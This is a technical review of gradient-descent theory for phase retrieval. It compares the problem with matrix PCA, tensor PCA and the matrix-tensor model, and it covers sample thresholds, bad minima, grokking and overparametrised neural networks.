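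The overlap therefore grows by a fraction 8η − 96η²d per step. This is largest at η = 1/(24d), where it equals 1/(6d). Larger steps add too much noise, and above η = 1/(12d) the overlap shrinks on average. Smaller steps waste measurements. Growing from 1/√d to a size that does not shrink with d then takes about

6d × ½ log d = 3d log d steps,

and each step uses up one measurement. For 10,000 unknowns that is about 276,000 measurements, or α ≈ 28. If the exponent were 1, order d measurements would be enough. Higher exponents, as in tensor problems, require higher powers of d.

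Most of the data therefore goes into finding the first useful overlap, a pattern Ben Arous and colleagues found for all but the simplest problems. Kovačević and colleagues cite a matching lower bound from the same work, under which online SGD needs at least order d log d measurements when it uses the correlation loss on the sphere and steps of at most order 1/d. They note that such a bound is difficult to prove for every batch size and step-size schedule.

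### Projecting onto one measurement at a time

Tan and Vershynin (2023) proved in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Initialization Solves Non-smooth, Non-convex Phase Retrieval* that online SGD on the amplitude loss recovers the signal from any starting point. They assumed noiseless real measurements and measurement vectors drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius √d, which are almost the same as Gaussian vectors in high dimension.

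With a step size of 1/d, their algorithm is the same as the randomised Kaczmarz method. The original Kaczmarz method solves a linear system by taking one equation at a time and moving the estimate to the nearest point that satisfies it. In phase retrieval, the points that satisfy each reading form two parallel planes, x · θ = √y and x · θ = −√y, and the algorithm moves to the closer one.

The two-dimensional example from the first section, with signal (2, 1), shows the process. Start from the wrong candidate (2, −1) and reuse the three measurements in a convenient order:

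| Measurement vector | Size of the projection | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | (3, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 3 | (2.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (2.5, 1) |
| (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 1) |

The estimate reaches the signal after five projections. Tan and Vershynin's theorem instead covers the case where every step uses a new measurement. The algorithm then needs on the order of d log d steps to get close to the signal, plus extra steps if the starting point has a very large norm. After that, the bound on the squared error halves about every 1.4d steps. As d grows, the probability that the guarantee holds approaches at least 0.8.

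Their proof tracks only two numbers, the squared length of the estimate and its projection s on the signal. The average push on s is

(1/d) [1 − s − (2φ − sin 2φ)/π],

where φ is the angle between the estimate and the signal, which has length one. For an estimate of length one near the equator, this is about 0.27s/d, which is again proportional to the overlap. The same rough calculation as before gives about 1.8d log d measurements, or α ≈ 17 for 10,000 unknowns.

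At a random start, however, the random fluctuations in s are as large as the average push. Tan and Vershynin found this the hardest part of the proof, and handled it by showing that the fluctuations are unlikely to leave s very close to zero. The noise helps directly here, because gradient descent on the population loss never leaves the equator if it starts exactly there, while online SGD gets a random push toward one of the poles.

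### Escape, reuse and step size

Stochastic methods do better for several reasons, which the experiments only partly separate. Multi-pass methods can succeed at α = 3, where online SGD cannot, because they reuse data. By the calculation above for the intensity loss, online SGD with 3d new measurements would multiply the overlap by only about e^{0.5} ≈ 1.6, which leaves it of order 1/√d.

Using each batch just twice is not enough for phase retrieval, although it can make a large difference in other problems. The first step on a measurement shifts its prediction by an amount that depends on the label. The second step then contains powers of the label, as if the algorithm had trained on transformed labels. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) describes this as lowering the exponent. According to *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025), this works only if the step is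 large enough, and with very small steps, reuse needs as much data as online SGD.

Kovačević and colleagues point out that the trick cannot remove the logarithm for phase retrieval. Any function of the reading y takes the same value for y* and −y*, so the exponent remains at least 2. Reusing all the data at every step can remove the logarithm, but only with a suitable loss, such as their capped correlation loss. With that loss, gradient flow on all the data needs only order d measurements, while online SGD still needs d log d. This gain comes from reuse alone, since gradient flow adds no noise.

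The advantage of multi-pass SGD over gradient descent, 30 per cent against 9, depends on the step size η. When Mignacco and colleagues reduced η from 0.01 to 0.0001, the curves for the two methods merged. Over a fixed time, the noise from independent batches has variance proportional to η(1 − b)/b, which vanishes as η shrinks. Persistent SGD still differs from gradient descent in this limit, because its batches last for a fixed time however small the steps are. Its advantage is therefore the clearest evidence that noise itself helps the estimate escape from bad minima.

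Kamali and Urbani (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent outperforms Gradient Descent in recovering a high-dimensional signal*, tested whether noise also lowers the recovery threshold. They studied a related problem in which each measurement is a random quadratic function of the signal, with a full random matrix in place of the products of the entries of x. Its DMFT equations are easier to solve over long times. They started from an overlap of 0.0001, used a step size of 0.1, and measured how long each algorithm took to get close to the signal. Fitting a power law to these times gave the α at which the time becomes infinite:

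| Batch fraction b | η(1 − b)/b | Fitted threshold α |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (gradient descent) | 0 | 2.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.84 |

Only the smallest batch made a substantial difference, and the thresholds are extrapolated. The algorithm divides the gradient by b, so at b = 0.1 each selected measurement moves the estimate ten times as far as in gradient descent. The result shows that SGD can outperform gradient descent at infinite size in a similar landscape, but it does not separate the effect of noise from the effect of larger steps.

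It also suggests that the threshold calculation for gradient descent doesn't apply directly to SGD. Gradient descent slows down as it approaches the threshold states, whereas SGD in this problem first settled into a steady state in which the noise kept the estimate moving. Recovery began when that steady state became unstable. Kamali and Urbani left the theory of this instability for future work.

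## How does it compare with matrix and tensor PCA?

In phase retrieval, the average slope near the equator is proportional to the overlap, as in matrix PCA (principal component analysis), and the landscape can have exponentially many bad minima, as in tensor PCA. In both PCA problems, the data are a single large array of numbers that contains the hidden vector θ* plus random noise. The matrix–tensor model combines the two problems, and physicists first used it to explain how gradient descent can succeed despite bad minima.

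### A signal in a noisy matrix

In matrix PCA the data are a symmetric d × d matrix

Y = s θ*θ*ᵀ + W,

where θ* has length one, s is the strength of the signal, and W is symmetric Gaussian noise whose off-diagonal entries have variance 1/d. The matrix θ*θ*ᵀ has rank one, because every row is a multiple of θ*. The maximum-likelihood estimate minimises L(θ) = −½ θᵀYθ over the unit sphere.

On average, this loss is −(s/2)q², so the slope toward the nearer pole is about s|q| near the equator. The population loss of phase retrieval, 4(1 − q²), also decreases in proportion to q². The noise adds a random error of about 1/√d to the slope along the signal. The overlap of a random start is also about 1/√d, so the ratio of slope to error is s in any dimension. For phase retrieval with the intensity loss, the ratio is √(α/3), which also does not depend on d.

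The landscape is simple. The loss is a quadratic form, so its only critical points are the d eigenvectors of Y and their negatives. At an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the Hessian has eigenvalues λ − λ′, where λ′ runs over the other eigenvalues of Y. These are all positive only for the leading eigenvector, so the loss has two minima, two maxima and 2d − 4 saddles, as the lecture notes by Bonnaire and colleagues explain, and both minima are global.

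In matrix PCA, the global minimum is the leading eigenvector of Y, and it can be useless for finding the signal. For large d, the eigenvalues of W fill the band from −2 to 2. If s is greater than 1, the leading eigenvalue of Y is s + 1/s, and its eigenvector has an overlap of √(1 − 1/s²) with the signal. For s = 2, these are 2.5 and about 0.87. If s is less than 1, the leading eigenvector has no overlap with the signal in the limit of large d. This change at s = 1 is the simplest example of a BBP transition.

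When s is greater than 1, gradient flow from a random start finds the signal in two stages. The loss first approaches −1, its value at the eigenvectors at the edge of the band. It stays near −1 for a time proportional to log d/(s + 1/s − 2), which is 55 times as long at s = 1.1 as at s = 2. The component along the leading eigenvector then dominates, and the loss drops to −½(s + 1/s), which is −1.25 for s = 2. A long plateau followed by a sudden drop in a training curve is therefore not evidence of bad minima, since matrix PCA produces the same curve and has only saddles.

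### A signal in a noisy tensor

A tensor of order k is an array with k indices, so a matrix has order 2. Emile Richard and Andrea Montanari introduced tensor PCA in 2014. For k = 3 the data are

Y_{ijl} = s√d θ*ᵢ θ*ⱼ θ*ₗ + G_{ijl},

where G is symmetrised standard Gaussian noise. The loss is −(1/√d) Σ Y_{ijl} θᵢθⱼθₗ, and its average is −s q³. For general k the average is −s qᵏ, so the slope near the equator is ks q^{k−1}.

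This slope is far weaker than in the matrix problem. With k = 3 and 10,000 unknowns, the slope at a typical random start is 3s/d = 0.0003s, while the error from the noise is about √(3/d) ≈ 0.017. For general k, the ratio of slope to error is

√k · s / d^{(k−2)/2}.

For the slope to be comparable in size to the noise, s must grow like d^{(k−2)/2}, which is 100 in this example. In *Algorithmic thresholds for tensor PCA* (2018), Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved that gradient flow and Langevin dynamics find the signal from a random start when s is well above this scale.

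Langevin dynamics has the additional difficulty that random kicks push the estimate back toward the equator, where nearly all the area of a high-dimensional sphere lies. Leaving aside the noise in the data, the overlap changes at a rate of

βks q^{k−1}(1 − q²) − q/2,

where β is the inverse temperature. For k = 2 both terms are proportional to q near the equator, so a fixed signal strength decides which one is larger. For k ≥ 3 the signal's term shrinks faster, and the overlap grows only if it already exceeds a value of order s^{−1/(k−2)}.

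The landscape has the same scale. The signal contributes terms of order q^{k−1} to the gradient and q^{k−2} to the Hessian. When k ≥ 3, both are zero on the equator, where the overlap q is 0, so no finite signal can destabilise the bad minima there. In *The landscape of the spiked tensor model* (2017), Gérard Ben Arous, Song Mei, Andrea Montanari and Mihai Nica calculated the average number of critical points at each overlap and loss. For k = 3, the number on the equator grows as 2^{d/2}. With 1,000 unknowns that is about 10¹⁵⁰, compared with 2,000 critical points for matrix PCA. Most of these are saddles. The number of minima grows only as about e^{0.013d}, which still gives roughly half a million at that size.

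As s increases, one isolated minimum separates from the band of bad minima and moves toward the signal, and at a larger s it becomes the global minimum. The band narrows to overlaps below order s^{−1/(k−2)} but never disappears. A random start lies outside it only when s reaches order d^{(k−2)/2}, the strength at which gradient flow starts to work. In *Sharp complexity asymptotics and topological trivialization for the (p,k) spiked tensor model*, Auffinger, Ben Arous and Li (2021) describe a similar landscape for a related family of models, with possibly exponentially many minima near the equator and only a few critical points at higher overlaps.

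### What efficient methods can do with a tensor

Other polynomial-time methods need a much weaker signal, of order d^{(k−2)/4}. The table gives the orders of magnitude for 10,000 unknowns, ignoring constants.

| Signal strength s needed | Any k ≥ 3 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | Constant | Constant | Constant |
| Best known efficient methods | d^{(k−2)/4} | 10 | 100 |
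| Gradient flow from a random start | d^{(k−2)/2} | 100 | 10,000 |

Tensor unfolding, one of the efficient methods, is easiest to follow for k = 4. It rearranges the d⁴ entries into a d² × d² matrix, which turns the problem into matrix PCA with d² unknowns. The signal becomes a rank-one matrix of strength s√d, and the largest eigenvalues of the noise are of order d. The signal therefore stands out when s exceeds order √d, which is d^{(k−2)/4} for k = 4.

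Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds at much smaller s. Their evidence is lower bounds against several families of algorithms and reductions from problems they believe are hard. The lattice method that closes the gap in noiseless phase retrieval does not apply here, because it needs almost exact readings and tensor PCA is noisy by definition. *A Smooth Computational Transition in Tensor PCA* (2025) finds no sharp polynomial-time threshold comparable to AMP's 1.13, since algorithms with larger polynomial running times can succeed at smaller constant multiples of d^{(k−2)/4}.

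Local methods seemed to need help from a global one to reach the lower scale until Das and Schramm (2026) proved, in *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA*, that Langevin dynamics can reach it from a random start if we average its path. For odd k, the algorithm first runs at a high temperature, where the estimate wanders over the whole sphere. Its average position points roughly along the gradient averaged over the sphere. The algorithm then restarts from that direction at a low temperature.

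Averaging helps because the noise in the gradient changes from place to place, while for odd k the signal's contribution always points toward θ*. For k = 3, the averaged gradient is proportional to the vector with entries Σⱼ Y_{ijj}. With 10,000 unknowns and s = 10, its overlap with the signal is about 0.17, compared with 0.01 for a random start. The low-temperature run needs an initial overlap of order 1/s = 0.1, so the average is close enough to start from. However, the theorem requires a long averaging run, with time of order d⁴ for k = 3. For even k, the average position contains no information, so the algorithm uses the leading eigenvector of a matrix of averaged products instead. Das and Schramm also proved a version for signals with ±1 entries.

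This result does not contradict the conjecture that Langevin dynamics at a fixed temperature fails below d^{(k−2)/2}. That conjecture is still open for uniformly random starts. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath proved failure only for starting points drawn from a distribution that depends on the noise.

To compare these strengths with a sampling ratio, suppose we observe n independent noisy copies of the tensor θ*ᵢθ*ⱼθ*ₗ, each with noise of size one per entry. Averaging them gives tensor PCA with s = √(n/d) = √α. Gradient flow then needs order d^{k−1} copies, while the best efficient methods need order d^{k/2}, the rate given in *Near-Optimal Tensor PCA via Normalized Stochastic Gradient Ascent with Overparameterization* (2025). For k = 3 and 10,000 unknowns, that is about 100 million copies for gradient flow and 1 million for the best efficient methods. In phase retrieval of the same size,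 a few tens of thousands of measurements are enough for both gradient descent and AMP. The gap between local and global methods is a constant factor in phase retrieval but grows as a power of d in tensor PCA.

### The matrix–tensor model

In the matrix–tensor model, the experimenter records both a matrix and a tensor of order k ≥ 3 that contain the same signal. Their noise levels are Δ₂ and Δₖ, so 1/Δ₂ measures how informative the matrix is. The scaling keeps both terms of the loss comparable as d grows. The average loss is

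−q²/(2Δ₂) − qᵏ/(kΔₖ),

and the slope near the equator is q/Δ₂ + q^{k−1}/Δₖ. The matrix supplies nearly all of this slope, while the tensor makes the landscape rugged.

In *Passed & Spurious* (2019), Sarao Mannelli, Krzakala and colleagues used the Kac–Rice formula to calculate where the bad minima vanish. They then solved equations for gradient flow in the limit of infinite d, starting from an overlap of 10⁻¹⁰. They measured how long the flow took to reach half its final overlap and extrapolated to the value of Δ₂ at which this time becomes infinite. Gradient flow succeeded at values of Δ₂ well inside the region where bad minima exist.

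Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, then explained why. Write C = 1/Δ₂ + (k−1)/Δₖ. On the equator, the Hessian is √C times

W + tI − b eeᵀ, with b = (1/Δ₂)/√C.

Here W is a random symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues fill the band from −2 to 2, I is the identity matrix, and e is the unit vector along the signal. As the loss falls, t increases and shifts the whole band upward, but the strength b of the signal term stays the same.

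The typical critical points with t = 2 are the threshold states, because the lower edge of their band is exactly zero. If b is at most 1, the signal's term has no effect on the edge of the band. If b exceeds 1, one eigenvalue separates from the band, and its position is √C times

t − b − 1/b.

At the threshold states this equals −(b − 1)²/b, which is negative for every b greater than 1, so these states gain a downhill direction toward the signal as soon as the eigenvalue leaves the band. At minima with lower loss, t is greater than 2, so the isolated eigenvalue is still positive when it first appears, and these minima become unstable later.

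Setting b = 1 gives the value of 1/Δ₂ at which gradient flow starts to work:

1/Δ₂ = ½ [1 + √(1 + 4(k − 1)/Δₖ)].

The table compares this formula with the other thresholds for k = 3, each of them a value of 1/Δ₂.

| Event as 1/Δ₂ increases | Δ₃ = 1 | Δ₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The best version of AMP starts to find the signal | 1 | 1 |
| AMP for the maximum-likelihood loss starts to find it | 1.62 | 1.21 |
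| Gradient flow starts to find it, by the formula | 2 | 1.37 |
| Gradient flow starts to find it, extrapolated from its convergence time | 1.97 | 1.35 |
| The last bad minima vanish | 2.57 | 1.57 |

The formula and the extrapolation differ by about 1.5 per cent. With Δ₃ = 1, gradient flow succeeds for 1/Δ₂ between 2 and 2.57 even though bad minima exist. As the tensor's noise grows, all these thresholds approach 1, the threshold of matrix PCA.

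Reducing the noise in the tensor makes it harder for gradient flow to find the signal. With Δ₃ = 0.01, the formula gives a threshold of 14.7 for gradient flow, while the leading eigenvector of the matrix alone finds the signal above 1. Near the equator the tensor's signal is negligible, so reducing its noise only makes the likelihood give more weight to the rugged term. Phase retrieval has a similar gap between the spectral method and gradient descent.

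Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also derived the formula without counting critical points. They used equations from spin-glass theory that track the overlap with the signal, the correlation between the estimate at two times, and its response to small disturbances. They let the flow settle near the threshold states and gave it a tiny overlap with the signal. Near the threshold, that overlap grows or shrinks at the rate

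1/Δ₂ − √C,

which changes sign exactly where b = 1. Both derivations use the standards of theoretical physics, so the formula remains a conjecture, but the agreement between them is good evidence for it.

They followed the loss in detail at four points with Δ₃ = 1:

| 1/Δ₂ | b | Bad minima present? | What the loss does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.80 | Yes | Settles at the threshold energy |
| 1.9 | 0.96 | Yes | Settles at the threshold energy |
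| 2.3 | 1.11 | Yes | Levels off near the threshold energy, then falls to the global minimum |
| 2.7 | 1.25 | No | The same, after a shorter plateau |

They then simulated gradient descent with 65,535 unknowns on 100 random instances and found very good agreement with the infinite-size equations. A full tensor of that size has nearly 5 × 10¹³ distinct entries, so they simulated a thinned version of the model that kept only about d² of them, adjusted to preserve the mean and variance of the loss.

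The number of bad minima in this model grows slowly with d. At 1/Δ₂ = 2.3 and Δ₃ = 1, the formula for the minima gives a complexity of about 0.0006 on the equator. Ignoring factors that the formula omits, that is about 10¹⁶ minima for 65,535 unknowns but only one or two for 1,000. An experiment meant to show gradient descent avoiding exponentially many minima at this point therefore needs tens of thousands of unknowns.

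### Phase retrieval as a matrix–tensor problem

Expanding the square in the intensity loss shows how close the two problems are:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ · θ)⁴ − (2/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · θ)² + (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ².

The first term comes from a tensor of order 4, and the second from the matrix (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, which the simplest spectral method uses. The first term has the same average, 3, at every point on the unit sphere, so it contains no information about the signal. The average slope therefore comes entirely from the matrix, and the tensor only adds ruggedness. The same is true of the matrix–tensor model near the equator.

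The lecture notes by Bonnaire and colleagues describe how a landscape of this type changes in the Gaussian setting, where it is the sum of a rugged random term and a signal term proportional to q². As the signal grows, the deepest minima leave the equator first. The region with exponentially many minima then splits into three bands, one around the equator and one on either side. The outer bands each shrink to a single minimum, and finally the minima around the equator disappear. If the signal term is of order 3 or more, the minima around the equator never disappear. Phase retrieval resembles the quadratic case, since its last bad minima are also on the equator and vanish at a finite α.

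### Noise that cancels at the signal

In the matrix–tensor model, the matrix noise and the tensor noise are independent. Both are still present at θ*, so they shift the global minimum away from the signal. With Δ₃ = 1 and 1/Δ₂ = 2.3, gradient flow succeeds but ends at an overlap of about 0.81. An overlap of 1 would require an infinitely strong signal.

In phase retrieval, the randomness in both terms comes from the same measurement vectors. At θ = θ*, each (xᵢ · θ)² equals yᵢ, so the three terms in the expansion become yᵢ², −2yᵢ² and yᵢ², which cancel. The loss and its gradient are therefore exactly zero at the signal for any data set. Noise in the readings would break this cancellation.

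This difference affects what counts as success. In the Gaussian models, the best gradient flow can do is reach the minimum closest to the signal, leaving an error that depends on the noise level. In phase retrieval, a run either reaches the signal up to sign or gets stuck, so experimenters can measure a success rate.

### Why the mathematics is harder

In the Gaussian models, the loss, gradient and Hessian at any point have a joint normal distribution, and the Hessian depends on the loss only through the shift t. Random matrix theory then gives explicit formulas for the complexity and the gradient flow threshold. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues found that the average and typical counts on the equator are equal or nearly equal, although part of their calculation uses the replica method.

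In phase retrieval, the Hessian's weights depend on how well the estimate fits each measurement, so Maillard and colleagues needed a numerical search, whereas the matrix–tensor model has a formula. As a result, estimates of the gradient-descent threshold for the normalised loss with a = 1 differ by up to 16 per cent. In the matrix–tensor model with k = 3, the formula and the numerical estimates agree almost perfectly.

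The same feature explains why the early downhill direction toward the signal can disappear during the descent in phase retrieval. Bonnaire and colleagues report that this does not happen in matrix–tensor PCA. The reason is that b, by its formula, is the same at every point on the equator, whatever the loss. The lowest eigenvector is therefore informative both at a random start and at the threshold states if b exceeds 1, and at neither if b is below 1. In phase retrieval, fitting the readings changes the weights, so the equivalent of b falls as the loss does.

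### Which model suits which question

The table compares the four models. The figures for the matrix–tensor model assume k = 3 and Δ₃ = 1, and those for phase retrieval use the normalised loss with a = 0.01.

| | Matrix PCA | Tensor PCA, k ≥ 3 | Matrix–tensor model | Phase retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average slope near the equator | Proportional to q | Proportional to q^{k−1} | Proportional to q | Proportional to q |
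| Bad minima | None | Exponentially many near the equator at any fixed s | Exponentially many until 1/Δ₂ = 2.57 | Exponentially many on average at small α, none above 7.49 |
| Gradient flow works from a random start | s above 1 | s above order d^{(k−2)/2} | 1/Δ₂ above 2 | α above about 4 |
| Overlap after success | Below 1 | Tends to 1, because s must grow with d | Below 1 | Exactly 1 |
| Informative Hessian on the equator | Everywhere if s exceeds 1 | Nowhere | Everywhere if 1/Δ₂ exceeds 2 | Can be present at the start and absent later |

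Matrix PCA suits questions about the weak starting slope, since it has no bad minima. Tensor PCA is the model for studying how much worse local search can perform than other efficient algorithms. The matrix–tensor model is the cleanest choice for testing whether, and exactly when, gradient descent avoids bad minima, because theorists can calculate both thresholds and check the dynamics independently.

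Phase retrieval is the best of the four for studying learning from a finite data set, because it is the only one in which a researcher can vary the number of examples and the loss function, or compare using each example once with reusing it.

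## What carries over to neural networks?

The mechanism that lets gradient descent escape bad minima also works for a neuron with a standard activation, and adding neurons usually reduces the amount of data needed for learning. The evidence comes from networks with one trained layer, mostly with Gaussian inputs.

### A GeLU neuron learning a square

In the earlier sections, the student neuron had the same activation as the teacher, σ(z) = z². *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) uses a different activation for the student but keeps the labels as noiseless intensity readings, y = (x · θ*)². Its main example is GeLU, σ(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GeLU is a smooth version of ReLU. It is close to z for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones, so a single GeLU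 neuron cannot reproduce a square.

The experiments used the Huber loss, which is half the squared error for errors up to 1 and grows linearly beyond that. Gradient descent on the full data set started from a random unit vector and ran for at most 1,000 steps. Each setting had 60 runs, with d from 1,000 to 4,000, and a run counted as a success if its final overlap with the signal was at least 0.5 in absolute value. The success rate and the typical final overlap both jumped from near 0 to near 1 at about α = 6.

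This agrees with their predicted α, at which the Hessian still has a downhill direction toward the signal late in the descent. They repeated the test with a capped square, σ(z) = 9(1 − e^{−z²/9}), which is close to z² for small inputs and levels off at 9.

| Activation (Huber loss) | Threshold at the random start | After 10 steps | Extrapolated to late times | Where simulated runs start to succeed |
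|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeLU | 4.35 | 5.85 | 6.05 | About 6 |
| Capped square | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | About 3.6 |

The threshold rises during training, as it does for the normalised loss with a = 1. Between 4.35 and 6.05, a GeLU neuron starts with a downhill direction toward the signal and then loses it. Montanari and Wang warn that runs of moderate size could therefore succeed with less data than the late-time threshold requires. The effect is small in their simulations, possibly because the starting and late thresholds are much closer together than they are for the normalised loss (1.13 and 6.55).

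The GeLU threshold of α = 6 is 12 times the α = 1/2 that the best spectral method needs for weak recovery. Montanari and Wang also started gradient descent from that method's estimate, and runs succeeded at α of roughly 1.2, about a fifth of the data that a random start needed. Part of this advantage comes from the definition of success, since the spectral estimate alone passes the 0.5 needed for success a little above α = 1, without any training.

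One explanation for the remaining gap treats training as an accidental spectral method. The first steps of gradient descent give each measurement a weight in the Hessian, and the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue then acts as the estimate. The activation, the loss and the step size determine those weights. Training does not tune them to detect the signal, so gradient descent of this kind generally needs more data than the best spectral method.

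### The theorem and the hypothesis

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues had to assume that a theorem about spectral methods still holds at a point that gradient descent has fitted to the same measurements. Montanari and Wang proved a result of this kind for any fixed number of gradient descent steps, as n and d grow together. Their theorem gives the band of Hessian eigenvalues, the position of the isolated eigenvalue, and the overlap of its eigenvector with the signal.

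The proof works because each gradient step reveals only a few linear combinations of the measurement vectors. Given the path so far, a Gaussian data matrix splits into a part that the path determines and a part that behaves like fresh Gaussian data. The rank of the determined part does not grow with d, so this part can add isolated eigenvalues but cannot move the band. Montanari and Wang show that only one equation produces eigenvectors aligned with the signal, the same one as for a spectral method with independent weights.

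The distribution of the weights comes from dynamical mean-field theory instead of the replica calculation, which Montanari and Wang think gives the correct picture but not, in general, exact values. The theorem requires a loss whose first and second derivatives with respect to the prediction are bounded, so it covers the Huber loss but not the usual phase retrieval losses.

The link to learning is still a hypothesis. Gradient descent takes time of order log d to leave the equator, and the theorem does not cover times that long. Montanari and Wang expect gradient descent to behave over that time as it would near a saddle with the Hessian they calculated, but they have no proof. The late-time version of the theorem also assumes that the predictions converge as the number of steps grows. The figure of 6.05 is extrapolated from the first 25 steps.

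### Grokking

Grokking is a delay between fitting the training data and performing well on new data. Alethea Power and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 for small networks that learned arithmetic tables. A GeLU neuron learning phase retrieval shows a similar delay. With d = 5,000 and α = 17.5, the training loss fell first, while the test loss stayed near its initial value and the neuron remained almost orthogonal to the signal. At about step 80 the neuron turned toward the signal. The test loss then fell to the level of the training loss, and both levelled off at about 0.6.

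Montanari and Wang explain this with the two stages of descent. In the first, the neuron can only overfit, because a bounded number of steps cannot find the signal. In the second, the negative eigenvalue of the Hessian amplifies the tiny initial overlap until the neuron points along the signal. The size of that eigenvalue sets the length of the delay, and it shrinks to zero as α approaches the threshold from above. Their runs with d = 5,000 followed this pattern:

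| α | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 | The overlap stayed near zero |
| 10 | The neuron found the signal at about step 300 |
| 15 | The neuron found the signal at about step 100 |
| 50 | Learning was fast, with almost no gap between training and test loss |

The delays give a rough estimate of the curvature. With step size η and lowest eigenvalue −λ, the overlap grows as about e^{ηλt}/√d after t steps. These runs used η = 0.5, so a delay of 300 steps corresponds to λ of about 0.03 and 100 steps to about 0.09. A small negative eigenvalue can therefore produce a long plateau. The runs also show that more data shortens grokking both by making the escape direction steeper and by leaving less room to overfit beforehand.

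The same pattern appeared with the capped square at α = 10 and with ReLU at α = 17.5. It differs from the original phenomenon in that a single GeLU neuron never fits the data well, whereas the networks of Power and colleagues fitted their training data almost perfectly long before they generalised. The account is convincing for this model, but these experiments do not test whether the same change in the Hessian causes the delay in larger networks.

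### Targets with an easy part

In most learning problems, unlike in phase retrieval, the gradient reveals part of the target from the start. Montanari and Wang's theory covers targets that depend on several hidden directions, and they classify each direction as easy or hard. When there is only one hidden direction, it is easy if some function of the label correlates with the input's projection on it. When there are several, a direction is hard if the input's projection on it averages to zero given the label and the projections on the other hidden directions.

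Take a label y = z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the projections of the input on two hidden directions. The sum s = z₁ + z₂ correlates with y, so the direction that defines it is easy. The difference t = z₁ − z₂ is hard, because swapping z₁ and z₂ changes its sign but leaves the label the same. Since z₁z₂ = (s² − t²)/4, the label determines

t² = 4s + s² − 4y.

Once a network knows s, learning the rest of the target is exactly a phase retrieval problem for t.

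Yatin Dandi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a suitable two-layer network learns the easy directions within a fixed number of gradient steps when n is proportional to d. Montanari and Wang proved that the network cannot detect the hard directions in that time, and that the Hessian develops a downhill direction toward them above a computable threshold. Gradient descent then moves to a saddle along the easy directions and leaves it along the hard ones. Phase retrieval is therefore a model for one stage of learning in a broader class of problems, although Montanari and Wang simulated only phase retrieval, where every hidden direction is hard.

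### Wider students at the starting point

A network with more neurons than its target needs is overparametrised. *Overparametrization bends the landscape* (Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota, 2025) studies this case with a student network of p quadratic neurons and a teacher network of p*. Each network outputs the average of its neurons' squared projections, so p = p* = 1 is ordinary phase retrieval. The paper uses the normalised loss and calculates the α at which the Hessian at a random start first has an eigenvector that overlaps with the teacher's weights.

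This threshold generally falls as the student gets wider. In the limit of a very wide student, taken after d goes to infinity, it is

α = p*(a + 1)/2.

As a tends to zero it approaches p*/2, the point where weak recovery first becomes possible for any method. For a teacher with one neuron, the thresholds compare as follows:

| Constant a in the normalised loss | Student with one neuron | Very wide student |
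|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.16 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 1.5 |

Width helps because it removes the noise that a random student's predictions add to the Hessian. With many neurons, the prediction is an average of many independent squares, which is close to 1 for every input. The weight in the Hessian then depends only on the reading y and is proportional to (1 − y)/(a + y). The lowest eigenvector of the Hessian is therefore the leading eigenvector of a spectral method with T(y) = (y − 1)/(y + a). Mondelli and Montanari's best function at α = 1/2 is (y − 1)/y, so when a is near zero, the lowest eigenvector of a very wide student's Hessian at initialisation is almost the optimal spectral estimate.

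The condition for the isolated eigenvalue also gives the threshold for p* = 1. At the transition the band has a thin edge, where the auxiliary number g equals α. With f = (1 − y)/(a + y), the fraction gf/(α + gf) then simplifies to (1 − y)/(1 + a), and the condition becomes α E[(1 − y)²]/(1 + a) = 1. Since E[(1 − y)²] = 2, the threshold is α = (1 + a)/2.

Increasing the width does not always help. As p grows, the transition changes from continuous to discontinuous, and near the width where this happens, adding neurons can raise the threshold slightly. This effect is probably not visible in matrices of realistic size, because they have an informative eigenvector well below a discontinuous threshold. Annesi and colleagues estimated the α at which the eigenvector stops being informative, and this estimate fell with every increase in width.

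All of this concerns the Hessian before training. Annesi and colleagues leave open how width affects the stability of the threshold states.

Simulations by Montanari and Wang suggest that width helps there too. With five GeLU neurons, gradient descent began to succeed at α of about 3.5, compared with 6 for one neuron. They counted a run as a success if at least one neuron had an overlap of 0.5 with the signal. At α = 3.5, the five-neuron network has 5d weights but only 3.5d training examples. When they increased the width in proportion to d, from 4 neurons at d = 400 to 12 at d = 1,200, the threshold rose slightly. They could not simulate networks wide enough to see whether the threshold keeps falling with width.

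### Why extra neurons remove bad minima

Extra neurons can also make the landscape benign. McRae (2025) proved this for the intensity loss in *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization*, using a student that sums the outputs of p quadratic neurons. If p is of order log d, a constant times d measurements is enough. With one neuron, the best known proof needs order d log d measurements.

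A simplified form of the argument takes a few lines. Let θ₁, …, θₚ be the student's weight vectors, and let rᵢ = Σₖ (xᵢ · θₖ)² be its prediction for the reading yᵢ. At a local minimum, scaling all the weights up or down cannot lower the loss, which gives

Σᵢ (rᵢ − yᵢ) rᵢ = 0.

Adding a small multiple of the signal to any one neuron cannot lower the loss either. Writing out the second-order change for each neuron and adding up the p conditions gives

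p Σᵢ (rᵢ − yᵢ) yᵢ + 2 Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ ≥ 0.

Together these imply

Σᵢ (rᵢ − yᵢ)² ≤ (2/(p + 2)) Σᵢ yᵢ².

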